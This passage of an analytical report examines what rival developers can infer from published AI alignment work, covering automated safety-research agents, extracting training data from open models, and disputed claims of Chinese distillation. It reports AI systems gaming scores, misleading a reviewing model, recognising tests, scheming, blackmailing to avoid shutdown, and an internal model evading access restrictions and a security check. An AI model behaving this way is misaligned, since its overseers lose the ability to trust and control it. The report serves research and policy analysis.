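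For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the trained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The check on general capability missed these losses because its samples were too small to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

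Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to devise methods, with up to eight hours per method. The participants produced 30 methods covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because their result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, while the people couldn't revise their methods after seeing a score. For deception, Anthropic's announcement reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. The 20% is an average over six human proposals, and the announcement gives Claude's lead over the best of them as only 20%. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference on average.

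A competitor reading the paper learns most about Anthropic's research tools, and can trace their development across publications. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already released an agent that trains models to correct safety failures. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had reported agents that outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Chen and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered. Without the forum where agents shared results, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but they ran each version only once, and repeated runs varied by more than this difference.

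The paper discloses that Anthropic's own model, Opus 4.8, cheated in 39 of its 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight attempts it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that its monitor had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tended to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. A competitor can infer that such monitoring would work less well on a model that kept its plans out of its reasoning.

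In another experiment, the researchers had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. That version had received some supervised training on alignment but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. From this, a competitor can learn that Anthropic starts alignment work before the main alignment stages. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in difficult conversations. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

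Chen and colleagues compared the 2,400 examples with two published training efforts, which used about 300,000 and over 1.4 million pairs of answers. Anthropic's announcement instead called the solution "roughly 15,000 times more efficient than our production alignment procedure". If that refers to the number of examples, the production procedure takes about 36 million (2,400 × 15,000). Outsiders could therefore use the announcement to estimate a quantity that the paper had not disclosed, but a competitor could not rely on the estimate because Anthropic did not define the measure, which might be something else such as computing time.

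A competitor could plan a budget from the reported costs and computing time. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the graphics processors. The researchers also ran the system on two much larger models, using twelve agents with eight processors each for a week, or about 16,000 processor-hours per model.

### What counts as sensitive know-how

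RAND, an American research organisation, has studied how developers could protect knowledge of this kind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats algorithmic insights as strategic assets and defines them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or other desirable features. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a rival that obtained the latest insights might save years of work.

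Such insights are hard to protect because they are often short enough to pass on in conversation. A developer can keep its model's parameters on a few secured servers, but its insights are in documents, code and employees' heads. The experts RAND consulted considered leaks through people highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, and the report lists casual conversations and conference talks among the major risks. It describes the protection needed against five levels of attacker, but leaves each organisation to decide which insights are worth protecting.

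An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that an insight may take very little text to convey. They first restricted agents working on sycophancy to training the small model by imitation, with almost any data the agents wanted to make. The best method closed 4.5% of the gap. The researchers then allowed one addition to the training objective, which a researcher could describe to a rival in a single sentence. The addition was a term that keeps the model's output close to that of a frozen copy of itself, and with it the best method closed 18.7%. Without these restrictions, the best method closed 26.4%. The researchers ran each version once, on one small model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

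RAND's definition would make that sentence sensitive only if the technique were new, but the agents had drawn on published research. The definition is more useful for sorting the contents of a disclosure than for judging a whole method. In OpenAI's account, for example, training on user ratings was not new, and the warning about combining them with other signals was useful but general. The weights given to each signal would have been specific know-how, but OpenAI did not disclose them.

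### Why alignment know-how can raise capability

RLHF is the standard example of an alignment method that also makes models more capable. Nothing in its mathematics is specific to safety. The reward model gives higher scores to answers people prefer, and people prefer correct and useful answers as well as polite ones. If a developer collects comparisons of computer programs instead of conversations, the same procedure trains a model to write better programs. OpenAI lists correctness and helpfulness alongside safety among the things its reward signals measure, and says that better signals produce better models. A rival that learns how to combine signals without letting one dominate can use that knowledge to improve correctness and helpfulness as well as safety.

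Graders can also serve both safety and capability. A grader that catches programs that cheat on their tests removes a safety problem and stops training from rewarding programs that don't work. Anthropic's automated researchers may be the clearest case of this double use, because the company has released the code that runs them. The agents propose a method, train a model, read the score and try again. This loop works the same way whatever the score measures, so a competitor could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics or programming.

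Failed experiments are also useful to a rival. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse. A competitor who reads this can skip the experiment and use several benchmarks from the start.

However, an alignment method does not always improve a model in other ways. The methods that Claude found made the small models worse at following instructions, so a rival that copied them might get a safer but less useful product. Whether disclosing a method raises a rival's capabilities depends on the method, and measuring its effect on general performance requires larger samples than Chen and colleagues used.

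### How much is common practice

Much of what these accounts disclose is already standard. OpenAI's sequence of pretraining, imitation and reinforcement learning appears in many public descriptions of language models. The Allen Institute for AI has also published the training data for its OLMo 2 models, including 939,000 examples for imitation, 378,000 for training on preferences and 29,900 for reinforcement learning.

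The agents also relied mostly on known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly in one well-known form. For deception, the best human and agent proposals both centered on training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. If an outsider can arrive at a method from published papers within a day, a competitor gains little when a developer discloses it.

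This argument is persuasive for the names of techniques and the general order of training, but weaker for details that come from a developer's own experience. The literature offers many plausible techniques for each failure, and the agents scored roughly 150 attempts to find the ones that worked best on a small model. Finding out which of them still work in a large commercial model costs far more. Chen and colleagues also limit their claims to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. If a failure has only just appeared in the most advanced models, a competitor may have no literature to consult.

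### What shared data and models add

If a developer shares a trained model, a recipient may be able to recover many of its training examples, even if the developer left them out of its paper. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) show how in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. They count examples that teach mathematics and reasoning, as well as safety, as "alignment data", and they note that developers usually regard such data as a significant competitive asset.

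Barbero and colleagues' method relies on the special markers that indicate where a user's message begins in a chat model's input. Developers introduce these markers only in post-training, so the model associates them with post-training data. The researchers gave the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 the opening marker with no message after it, and the model made up a user's question and answered it. They repeated this a million times and compared the results with the real training examples, which are public.

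Few of the samples were exact copies. The researchers looked for close matches with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a sample as memorised if its similarity to a real example was at least 0.95 on a scale where identical texts score 1. One sample reproduced a mathematics problem and its solution but with different wrong answers in the list of options. A character-by-character comparison scored the pair at 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, while the embedding model scored it at 0.99. The researchers estimate that character matching undercounts extractable data by at least a factor of ten.

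Barbero and colleagues report the distribution of how closely the samples matched each training example, rather than a single recovery rate. The model was more likely to reproduce an example if similar ones had appeared earlier in training, or if the example was one of many versions of the same problem.

The researchers also measured how much of the original training's benefit the extracted data could recover. They trained one copy of a smaller OLMo 2 model on the original imitation data and another on about 930,000 extracted examples, after some filtering by a Google model. Across eight standard tests, the copy trained on extracted data averaged 49.7% and the other 50.9%. On six of the tests, the extracted-data copy scored within a point of the other or beat it. On the remaining two, it scored 17.1% against 20.8% on hard mathematics and 50.3% against 66.2% on following instructions. These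 figures somewhat overstate how much the extracted data recovered, since the model would have answered some of the questions correctly before either kind of training.

Data from reinforcement learning also leaked, which surprised the researchers because this training does not directly teach a model to repeat its prompts. They trained a model on 57,000 public mathematics problems, extracted the same number of problems from it and trained a fresh model on those. The fresh model performed about as well as the original on four mathematics tests.

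A rival that receives an open-weight model could therefore obtain a usable substitute for much of the data that shaped the model. Without the original data, it could not tell which samples were genuine, but it could still train on them. It would also see which kinds of task the developer had chosen. The extracted text does not directly contain the weights of the reward signals or a grader's instructions, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's parameters can reveal some of the techniques behind it. None of the eight tests measured whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so the experiment is better evidence that a rival could recover useful abilities than that it could recover safe behaviour.

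The method doesn't apply directly to a model that a developer keeps on its own servers, because the developer's software adds the markers and users cannot send a marker without a message. Barbero and colleagues think a user might still get around this by imitating the markers' effect, but they tested only open models.

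## What a method shows about capability and schedule

Rivals can learn something about the abilities of a model they can't access from the alignment methods its developer publishes, because some methods have no use until a model reaches a certain level of ability. A developer has no reason to build a monitor that reviews days of a model's work if the model loses track of its task after ten minutes, or to allow for models that recognise tests until its own can tell a test from ordinary use. When a developer publishes such a method, readers may reasonably suspect that it has a model that needs it. The names and dates in the publication help them work out when that model existed.

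### Models that recognise tests

In September 2025 OpenAI published a study of scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other aim. OpenAI conducted the study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. According to *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the researchers used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, counting cases in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. They found such actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and in models from Google and Anthropic.

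OpenAI then used deliberative alignment to train versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them in writing before acting. The principles ruled out covert actions and strategic deception, and required the models to report violations and to refuse and alert someone if they could not comply. To check that the training worked in new situations, the researchers used 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

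The models might have behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, the models took covert actions more often, and when they inserted such remarks, the models did so less often. This awareness also rose during the anti-scheming training, so OpenAI could not rule out that it explained some of the improvement.

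Readers can be confident from this experiment that the models sometimes recognised tests, because the researchers removed remarks in which the models said so. The ability can also arise unintentionally, since OpenAI saw test awareness rise during ordinary reinforcement learning meant to improve capability. A rival with a similar training process should expect the same of its own models.

But readers cannot conclude that OpenAI had a model capable of seriously harmful scheming. OpenAI described that as a future risk it was preparing for, and said models in use at the time had little opportunity to cause such harm.

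### Working back from a table of results

To show that a fix works, researchers have to report how the model behaved without it. In the anti-scheming study, the models without the fix were o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI had released in April 2025. The 13% therefore applies to a product people were using, and the 0.4% to an experimental version that OpenAI did not say it had released. A rival that remembered only the 0.4% would think the product behaved much better than it did.

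Readers can work out an omitted "before" figure if the text gives the "after" figure and the size of the improvement. Suppose a developer reports only that a model now misbehaves 0.4% of the time and that training made this 30 times rarer. Multiplying the two gives an original rate of 12%, or between 10.5% and 13.5% allowing for rounding in the 0.4%.

A second test can reveal more than the main one. OpenAI also tried the anti-scheming training on conversations resembling real use, such as ones where ChatGPT might claim to have finished a task when it hadn't. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a reduction by a factor of about 2, compared with about 30 on the scheming tests. OpenAI warned that it had measured the two differently and said it did not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. A rival still learns that a fix that looked nearly complete in purpose-built tests left a lot of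 deception in more ordinary conversations.

Failure rates are poor measures of ability. One clear success shows that a model can do something, but a rate near zero may mean only that the model has learned not to do it.

Readers also need to know which model a "before" figure belongs to. Anthropic has published several such figures for what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own in a fictional scenario does something seriously unethical to achieve its goal. In the best-known scenario, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives a rate for a released model. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), adds rates from experiments.

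| Rate before the fix | Model | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 96% | Claude Opus 4, a released model | Blackmail |
| 65% | Apparently an experimental model with little training after pretraining | Blackmail |
| 22% | Claude Sonnet 4, a released model | Average of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime |

All three figures are accurate, but a rival could misread them. The 65% is not the rate for an Anthropic product, and the 96% and 22% come from different tests as well as different models.

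### An internal model that kept trying

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* noted that the public had no access to the model. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. The model proved that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the model's proof. OpenAI said the model was a general-purpose one that it had not trained specifically for mathematics.

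OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reported that the same model had misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods and was allowing limited internal use under monitoring. In one case the model got around restrictions on outside access and posted its work on a public website, although its instructions were to share the work only inside the company. In another it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' solutions to a problem. OpenAI paused access, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access.

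The May announcement showed that the model could sustain a long mathematical argument. The July post added that the model persisted when blocked. Earlier OpenAI models had stopped when they met the same restrictions, but this one searched for about an hour and found a way past them.

Readers can also learn about the model from the repairs. OpenAI trained it to remember instructions better because its models had tended to lose track of them during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of a model's steps and can pause the work, because the model had combined steps that each looked acceptable into a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI would have little need for such a monitor if its models stopped at the first obstacle, so they probably keep working past some obstacles.

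OpenAI wrote that long-running models as a class may act for hours, days or even weeks, but it did not say how long this one had worked on any task or how often it succeeded. The post is therefore good evidence of the kind of ability the model had, but weak evidence of the extent of that ability.

The model's posted work can be roughly compared with that of released models because it was an entry in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The entry contained a new way of lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, and six successive records later cited it. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports how two released models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, performed when the AI company Prime Intellect had them work on the same contest for about two weeks. They made roughly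 10,000 training runs and were good at tuning and combining known techniques, but they could not improve on the baseline when Prime Intellect required them to use only new ideas.

A rival would have little evidence for concluding that OpenAI's internal model was more inventive than either released model, because OpenAI did not say how many attempts its model had made or how much computing power it had used. Prime Intellect also considered its own results a lower bound on what released models could do.

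### Putting dates on a system

A reader can estimate when a system existed by finding events that must have come before it and events that must have come after it. The date falls between the latest of the earlier events and the earliest of the later ones. Model names often help identify these events, because developers announce their releases.

OpenAI's internal model must have existed by 20 May, when the company announced the proof, and evidence from the contest dates it slightly earlier. On 14 May Prime Intellect reported that Opus 4.7 had set a record of 2,930 steps. In July OpenAI listed that record among those citing its own model's entry, so the model was in use before 14 May. Prime Intellect's article does not mention OpenAI's model, so readers could not make the connection until OpenAI disclosed it in a footnote.

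These accounts don't give an earliest date for the model. OpenAI said it had begun restoring access "several weeks" before 20 July, but did not say when it had paused it. OpenAI wrote of a single model, but developers often keep training a model while they use it, so the version that entered the contest may not have been the version that disproved the conjecture.

Researchers sometimes reveal a date while explaining why an experiment was sound. To show that their models could not have read about the blackmail test during training, Kutasov and colleagues noted that Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had both finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test on 20 June 2025. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 on 15 October, so a rival can work out that more than three and a half months passed between the end of the model's pretraining and its release, assuming that "pretrained" refers to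 the whole of the first stage. OpenAI's remark about when GPT-5.5 started training allowed a similar but less precise calculation.

### How long publication lags behind use

Statements about production use also allow readers to estimate how old a method was when its developer published it. Anthropic published the work of Kutasov and colleagues on 8 May 2026. They say that the company decided to improve its safety training after finding agentic misalignment in the Claude 4 models, which it released on 22 May 2025, and that it applied the new methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. If it first used the methods in production between those two releases, the gap between first use and publication was

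- at least 165 days, counting from the release of Opus 4.5
- at most 351 days, counting from the release of Claude 4.

The true gap is longer than the minimum, because Anthropic had to train Opus 4.5 before releasing it.

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and Haiku 4.5 two weeks later, and it had trained both on invented scenarios that closely resembled the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues came to think that this approach treated the symptom rather than the underlying problem. Anthropic would probably have used the better methods in those models if they had been ready, so it probably first used them in production in the later part of the range.

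One of the new methods was older than its first use in production. It used a dataset of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Only about 3 million tokens (fragments of text that a model processes) of this data did as well on the tests as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. Kutasov and colleagues generated the advice with Sonnet 4, which they describe as the most capable model with the best default behaviour for the job. This suggests that they built the dataset before they had Sonnet 4.5, and so more than seven months before publication. They might have used an older model for other reasons, such as keeping their experiments comparable.

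In its shorter account, Anthropic wrote that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. Someone who read only that might date the new methods to Haiku 4.5, some 40 days too early. Anthropic also introduced several methods over this period, along with more routine improvements to its training, and did not date each one separately.

The same calculation is possible for the two OpenAI publications. OpenAI said its work on scheming predated GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025.

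| Publication | Evidence of earlier use | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on scheming, 17 September 2025 | Study predates GPT-5, released 7 August 2025 | 41 days |
| OpenAI on long-running models, 20 July 2026 | Model's contest entry predates 14 May 2026 | 67 days |
| Kutasov and colleagues, 8 May 2026 | Methods used in Opus 4.5, released 24 November 2025 | 165 days |

These gaps start from different events: an investigation for scheming, an incident for the long-running model, and the use of a finished method in a product for Anthropic. Three publications with convenient dates also can't establish a typical lag. Still, a rival that read any of them on the day it appeared learned about work that was at least about six weeks old.

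### Small models, selective publication and silence

Estimates of a developer's best capabilities can be badly wrong if they are based on its experiments. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.7 when it published the work of Kutasov and colleagues, yet most of the experiments used Sonnet 4, which was almost a year old, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. A rival that took these as Anthropic's best models would have greatly underestimated the company. The researchers used older models because these could not have learned about the test in pretraining, and smaller ones because they are cheaper to train repeatedly, not to hide anything. They acknowledged that they had no systematic evidence of how their methods would work at larger scales, so a rival could not learn that from them either.

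Developers also choose what to publish, and they may have reasons to exaggerate. A developer that reports that its model found a way around its restrictions admits a failure but also advertises the model's ability. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that OpenAI kept the July post off its official account because it worried that people would take it for hype. Readers have less reason to discount such reports when outsiders can check some of the evidence, as they could with the geometry proof and the contest entry. Outsiders cannot similarly check OpenAI's statement that all the misbehaviour its new safeguards missed was of low severity.

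Developers cannot report incidents they never notice. thezvi observes that when models have escaped their restrictions, they have mostly done so to announce that they had finished a task, which made the escapes easy to spot. Models may also have escaped for other reasons without anyone finding out. A developer that publishes nothing may therefore have no capable model, have one that behaves well, have missed the problem, or have decided to keep it private.

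An invented example shows how little silence tells a rival. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a developer has a model that can work alone for days. It estimates that a developer with such a model would publish a method for monitoring it within a year with a probability of 0.3, and that a developer without one would publish the same method as advance research with a probability of 0.05. If the developer publishes, the probability that it has the model rises from 50% to

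0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05) ≈ 86%.

If it publishes nothing, the probability falls only to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.95) ≈ 42%.

A developer's silence is weak evidence about whether it has the model, because most developers would stay silent either way. Silence would be stronger evidence if the law required developers to report such methods and they generally complied.

### Comparison with capability indices and release dates

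Rivals can already consult public indices that rate models on a common scale. Some combine results from many tests, while others estimate how long a task a model can complete. An index is much better than an alignment paper for ranking developers, because it compares many models on the same tasks, while researchers writing a paper choose tests that suit their own question. But an index can include an ability only after someone has measured it, which for outsiders usually means after release. Likewise, a release date shows only when a developer made a model available, and the model may have existed for months before then.

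For models already on the market, an alignment method reveals little about schedule and only some detail about capability. Anyone could have tested o3 and o4-mini for covert actions in the five months before OpenAI published its results. Evaluation awareness was harder for a rival to study because OpenAI hid the models' full reasoning from users. Even Apollo needed special access to read it, and OpenAI limited the volume of that access and ended it with the project.

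Outsiders could not test the long-running model, so the July post revealed more about it. Rivals learned that OpenAI had been using the model internally, that the model persisted when it met obstacles, and that the company had paused access to it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by thezvi, called it a "well loved system" and said that withdrawing it sacrificed "internal acceleration". A rival could infer that the model had been speeding up work inside OpenAI and that the company had lost some of that help for a time, though not how much or for how long. The post revealed much less about when the model existed. Rivals had known since 20 May that OpenAI had it, and the footnote about the contest showed only that it existed by about a week earlier.

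## How much a rival learns that it did not already know

A disclosure's marginal information is what it adds to what a reader already knew or could easily find out. It depends on the reader as well as the text, so a developer can't estimate it without estimating what its rival knows. For example, a rival that had missed OpenAI's May announcement of the geometry proof learned more from the company's July post than one that had seen the announcement.

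### Calculating marginal information

Bayes' rule shows how far a disclosure should move a rival's beliefs. Let F mean that a certain failure occurred in a developer's models, and let D mean that the developer published a fix for it. After seeing the fix, the rival should believe in the failure with probability

P(F | D) = P(D | F) × P(F) / [P(D | F) × P(F) + P(D | not F) × P(not F)].

As a made-up example, suppose the developer publishes a fix with probability 0.5 if the failure occurred and 0.1 if it did not, because developers sometimes publish precautions. A rival that thought the failure 70% likely would raise its estimate to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.03), or about 92%, after seeing the fix.

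| Rival's belief beforehand | If the developer publishes | If it publishes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | 56% |
| 95% | 99% | 91% |

Publication multiplies the odds that both rivals assign to the failure by five, but the rival that started at 95% rises only to about 99%. Silence lowers the odds, because this developer publishes half of its genuine fixes.

Information theory puts the same idea into a single number. It measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question that a rival answers "yes" with probability p, the uncertainty is

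H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is one bit at 50% and zero when the rival is certain. Now let S stand for the developer's secrets, D for whatever it discloses (including nothing) and K for what the rival already knows. The marginal information is the conditional mutual information,

I(S; D | K) = H(S | K) − H(S | D, K).

This is the rival's uncertainty about the secrets before the disclosure, minus its average uncertainty afterwards.

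The rival whose initial estimate is 70% starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty. The developer has a 38% chance of publishing, which would cut the uncertainty to 0.40 bits. It has a 62% chance of staying silent, which would raise the uncertainty to 0.99 bits because the rival's estimate would fall to 56%, closer to an even bet. The average uncertainty afterward is 0.76 bits, so the marginal information is 0.12 bits. For the rival whose initial estimate is 95%, it is 0.025 bits, about a fifth as much.

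The rival's other sources of evidence enter through K. Suppose the first rival can test the developer's product, and the test catches the failure 90% of the time when it is there and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't. A positive result takes the rival from 70% to about 98%. If the developer then publishes its fix, the rival gains less than two further percentage points. (The calculation assumes that the test result has no bearing on whether the developer publishes.)

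The harm from a disclosure depends on whether it changes a rival's decisions, not on how many bits the rival gains. A rival that learns which of two equally likely codenames a model has gains a full bit it cannot use, whereas 0.12 bits might concern a fault that lets outsiders take over the model. If both rivals would look for the fault only once they were 90% sure it existed, publication would prompt the first to start looking, but the second was already that sure and would have looked anyway.

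The formula also assumes that the rival instantly draws every conclusion its knowledge allows. If a rival could derive a method from papers it already has, but only after a month's work, the formula would count publication as zero bits even though it saves the rival a month. An estimate of marginal information therefore needs a second figure for the time or money the rival would have spent to get the same result.

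### What anyone can read or test

Rivals already have what developers publish about themselves. The leading American companies publish system cards. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, also voluntarily share a version of the goals they train their models to pursue, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

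Chinese companies disclose less information of this kind. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded companies on information sharing, giving Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and DeepSeek a D−. The grades are only a rough guide to what a rival can read, since just two of the ten indicators behind them concern technical documents (system prompts and behaviour specifications). The others cover matters such as voluntary commitments and incident reporting. Chinese developers also release many open-weight models, which American engineers can examine directly even when the documents are incomplete. Still, a Chinese reader of an American alignment paper probably knows more about the company that wrote it than an American reader of a Chinese paper would.

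A rival can also test any model that is on sale. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but resellers get around this with networks of false accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Buyers with that much access could run almost any behavioural test they could devise on a released model, but they would learn much less about unreleased models or about why a released one behaved as it did.

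### The claims about Chinese distillation

American companies and officials complained more in 2026 about distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, than about any other way rivals gain knowledge. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation. Distillation is authorized when a company uses its own models or an open model whose licence permits it. In adversarial distillation, the copier usually gets access covertly or indirectly, sees only the model's outputs and often breaks the terms of use. The brief names no Chinese company and gives no figures.

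Most of the figures come from Anthropic. It published the first set in February, accusing three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 more, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight*. In a September report it accused seven companies, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

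| Anthropic's claim | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Not given |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
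| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. DeepSeek's traffic in July averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than five times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. But not all exchanges were necessarily used for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot passed Claude's answers off as its own model's. It also says Alibaba used Claude for engineering work on its training systems.

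Outsiders cannot check these counts, because only Anthropic has the records. The company says it used network addresses, account data and other companies' observations to identify the firms in its February report, and that it traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. This evidence is specific, but Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and in the same announcement it argued that its findings strengthened the case for limiting chip exports to China. Alibaba has denied wrongdoing, and Business Standard noted that nobody had independently verified the claims against it.

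Other American accusers have been less exact. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's progress rested on continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American laboratories (Liu, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, 2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

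The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge baseless. It described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide and said American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. In these replies, Chinese officials mostly dispute that distillation is wrong and do not address the numbers.

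The most important disagreement about marginal information is over how much distillation contributes. Toner told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, but that public information did not show how much it helped them. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. She explained that distillation mainly produces training data, and that a developer still needs the rest of the training process.

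In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, tried to estimate distillation's contribution using Anthropic's February figures. He judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. If the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax averaged 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two firms would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly at MiniMax. Olmo 3's examples for imitation came to 20 billion tokens, so this would be enough to improve a model meaningfully. Lambert still didn't consider distillation a crucial factor, partly because training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, and finding out which answers help is a research problem.

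In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important. It helps most at the imitation stage, especially when a developer enters a new field without good examples of its own. More of a model's final performance now comes from reinforcement learning, where the model has to learn from its own attempts, which another company's model cannot supply. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that distillation is useful but far from the main cause of Chinese AI progress.

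Toner's testimony and Lambert's estimate both predate the much larger counts of September, so the agencies may have had better evidence. But the agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those are evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, not of how much their models improved. Some of the agencies' dates are also hard to accept. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in early 2025, but GPT-5 wasn't available until August of that year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't available until September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

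Better evidence may come from what happens when distillation becomes harder. On 12 October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers could extract, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, releases should now slow down or improve less. Lin reported in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next flagship model, expected in November, was late. But an American rule limiting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

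### What distillers learn about alignment

Distillers mostly want capabilities. Anthropic's February report lists coding, tool use and reasoning among the main targets. But some of what distillers collect overlaps with what an alignment paper might disclose.

Graders are the clearest example. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against written criteria, making Claude a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more ambitious version, in which the copier asks a model to explain its whole grading method, including how it spots errors and how it weighs one quality against another. A rival that has done this would learn less from a published rubric. But it couldn't be sure that the criteria a model gives when asked are the ones its developer used to train it.

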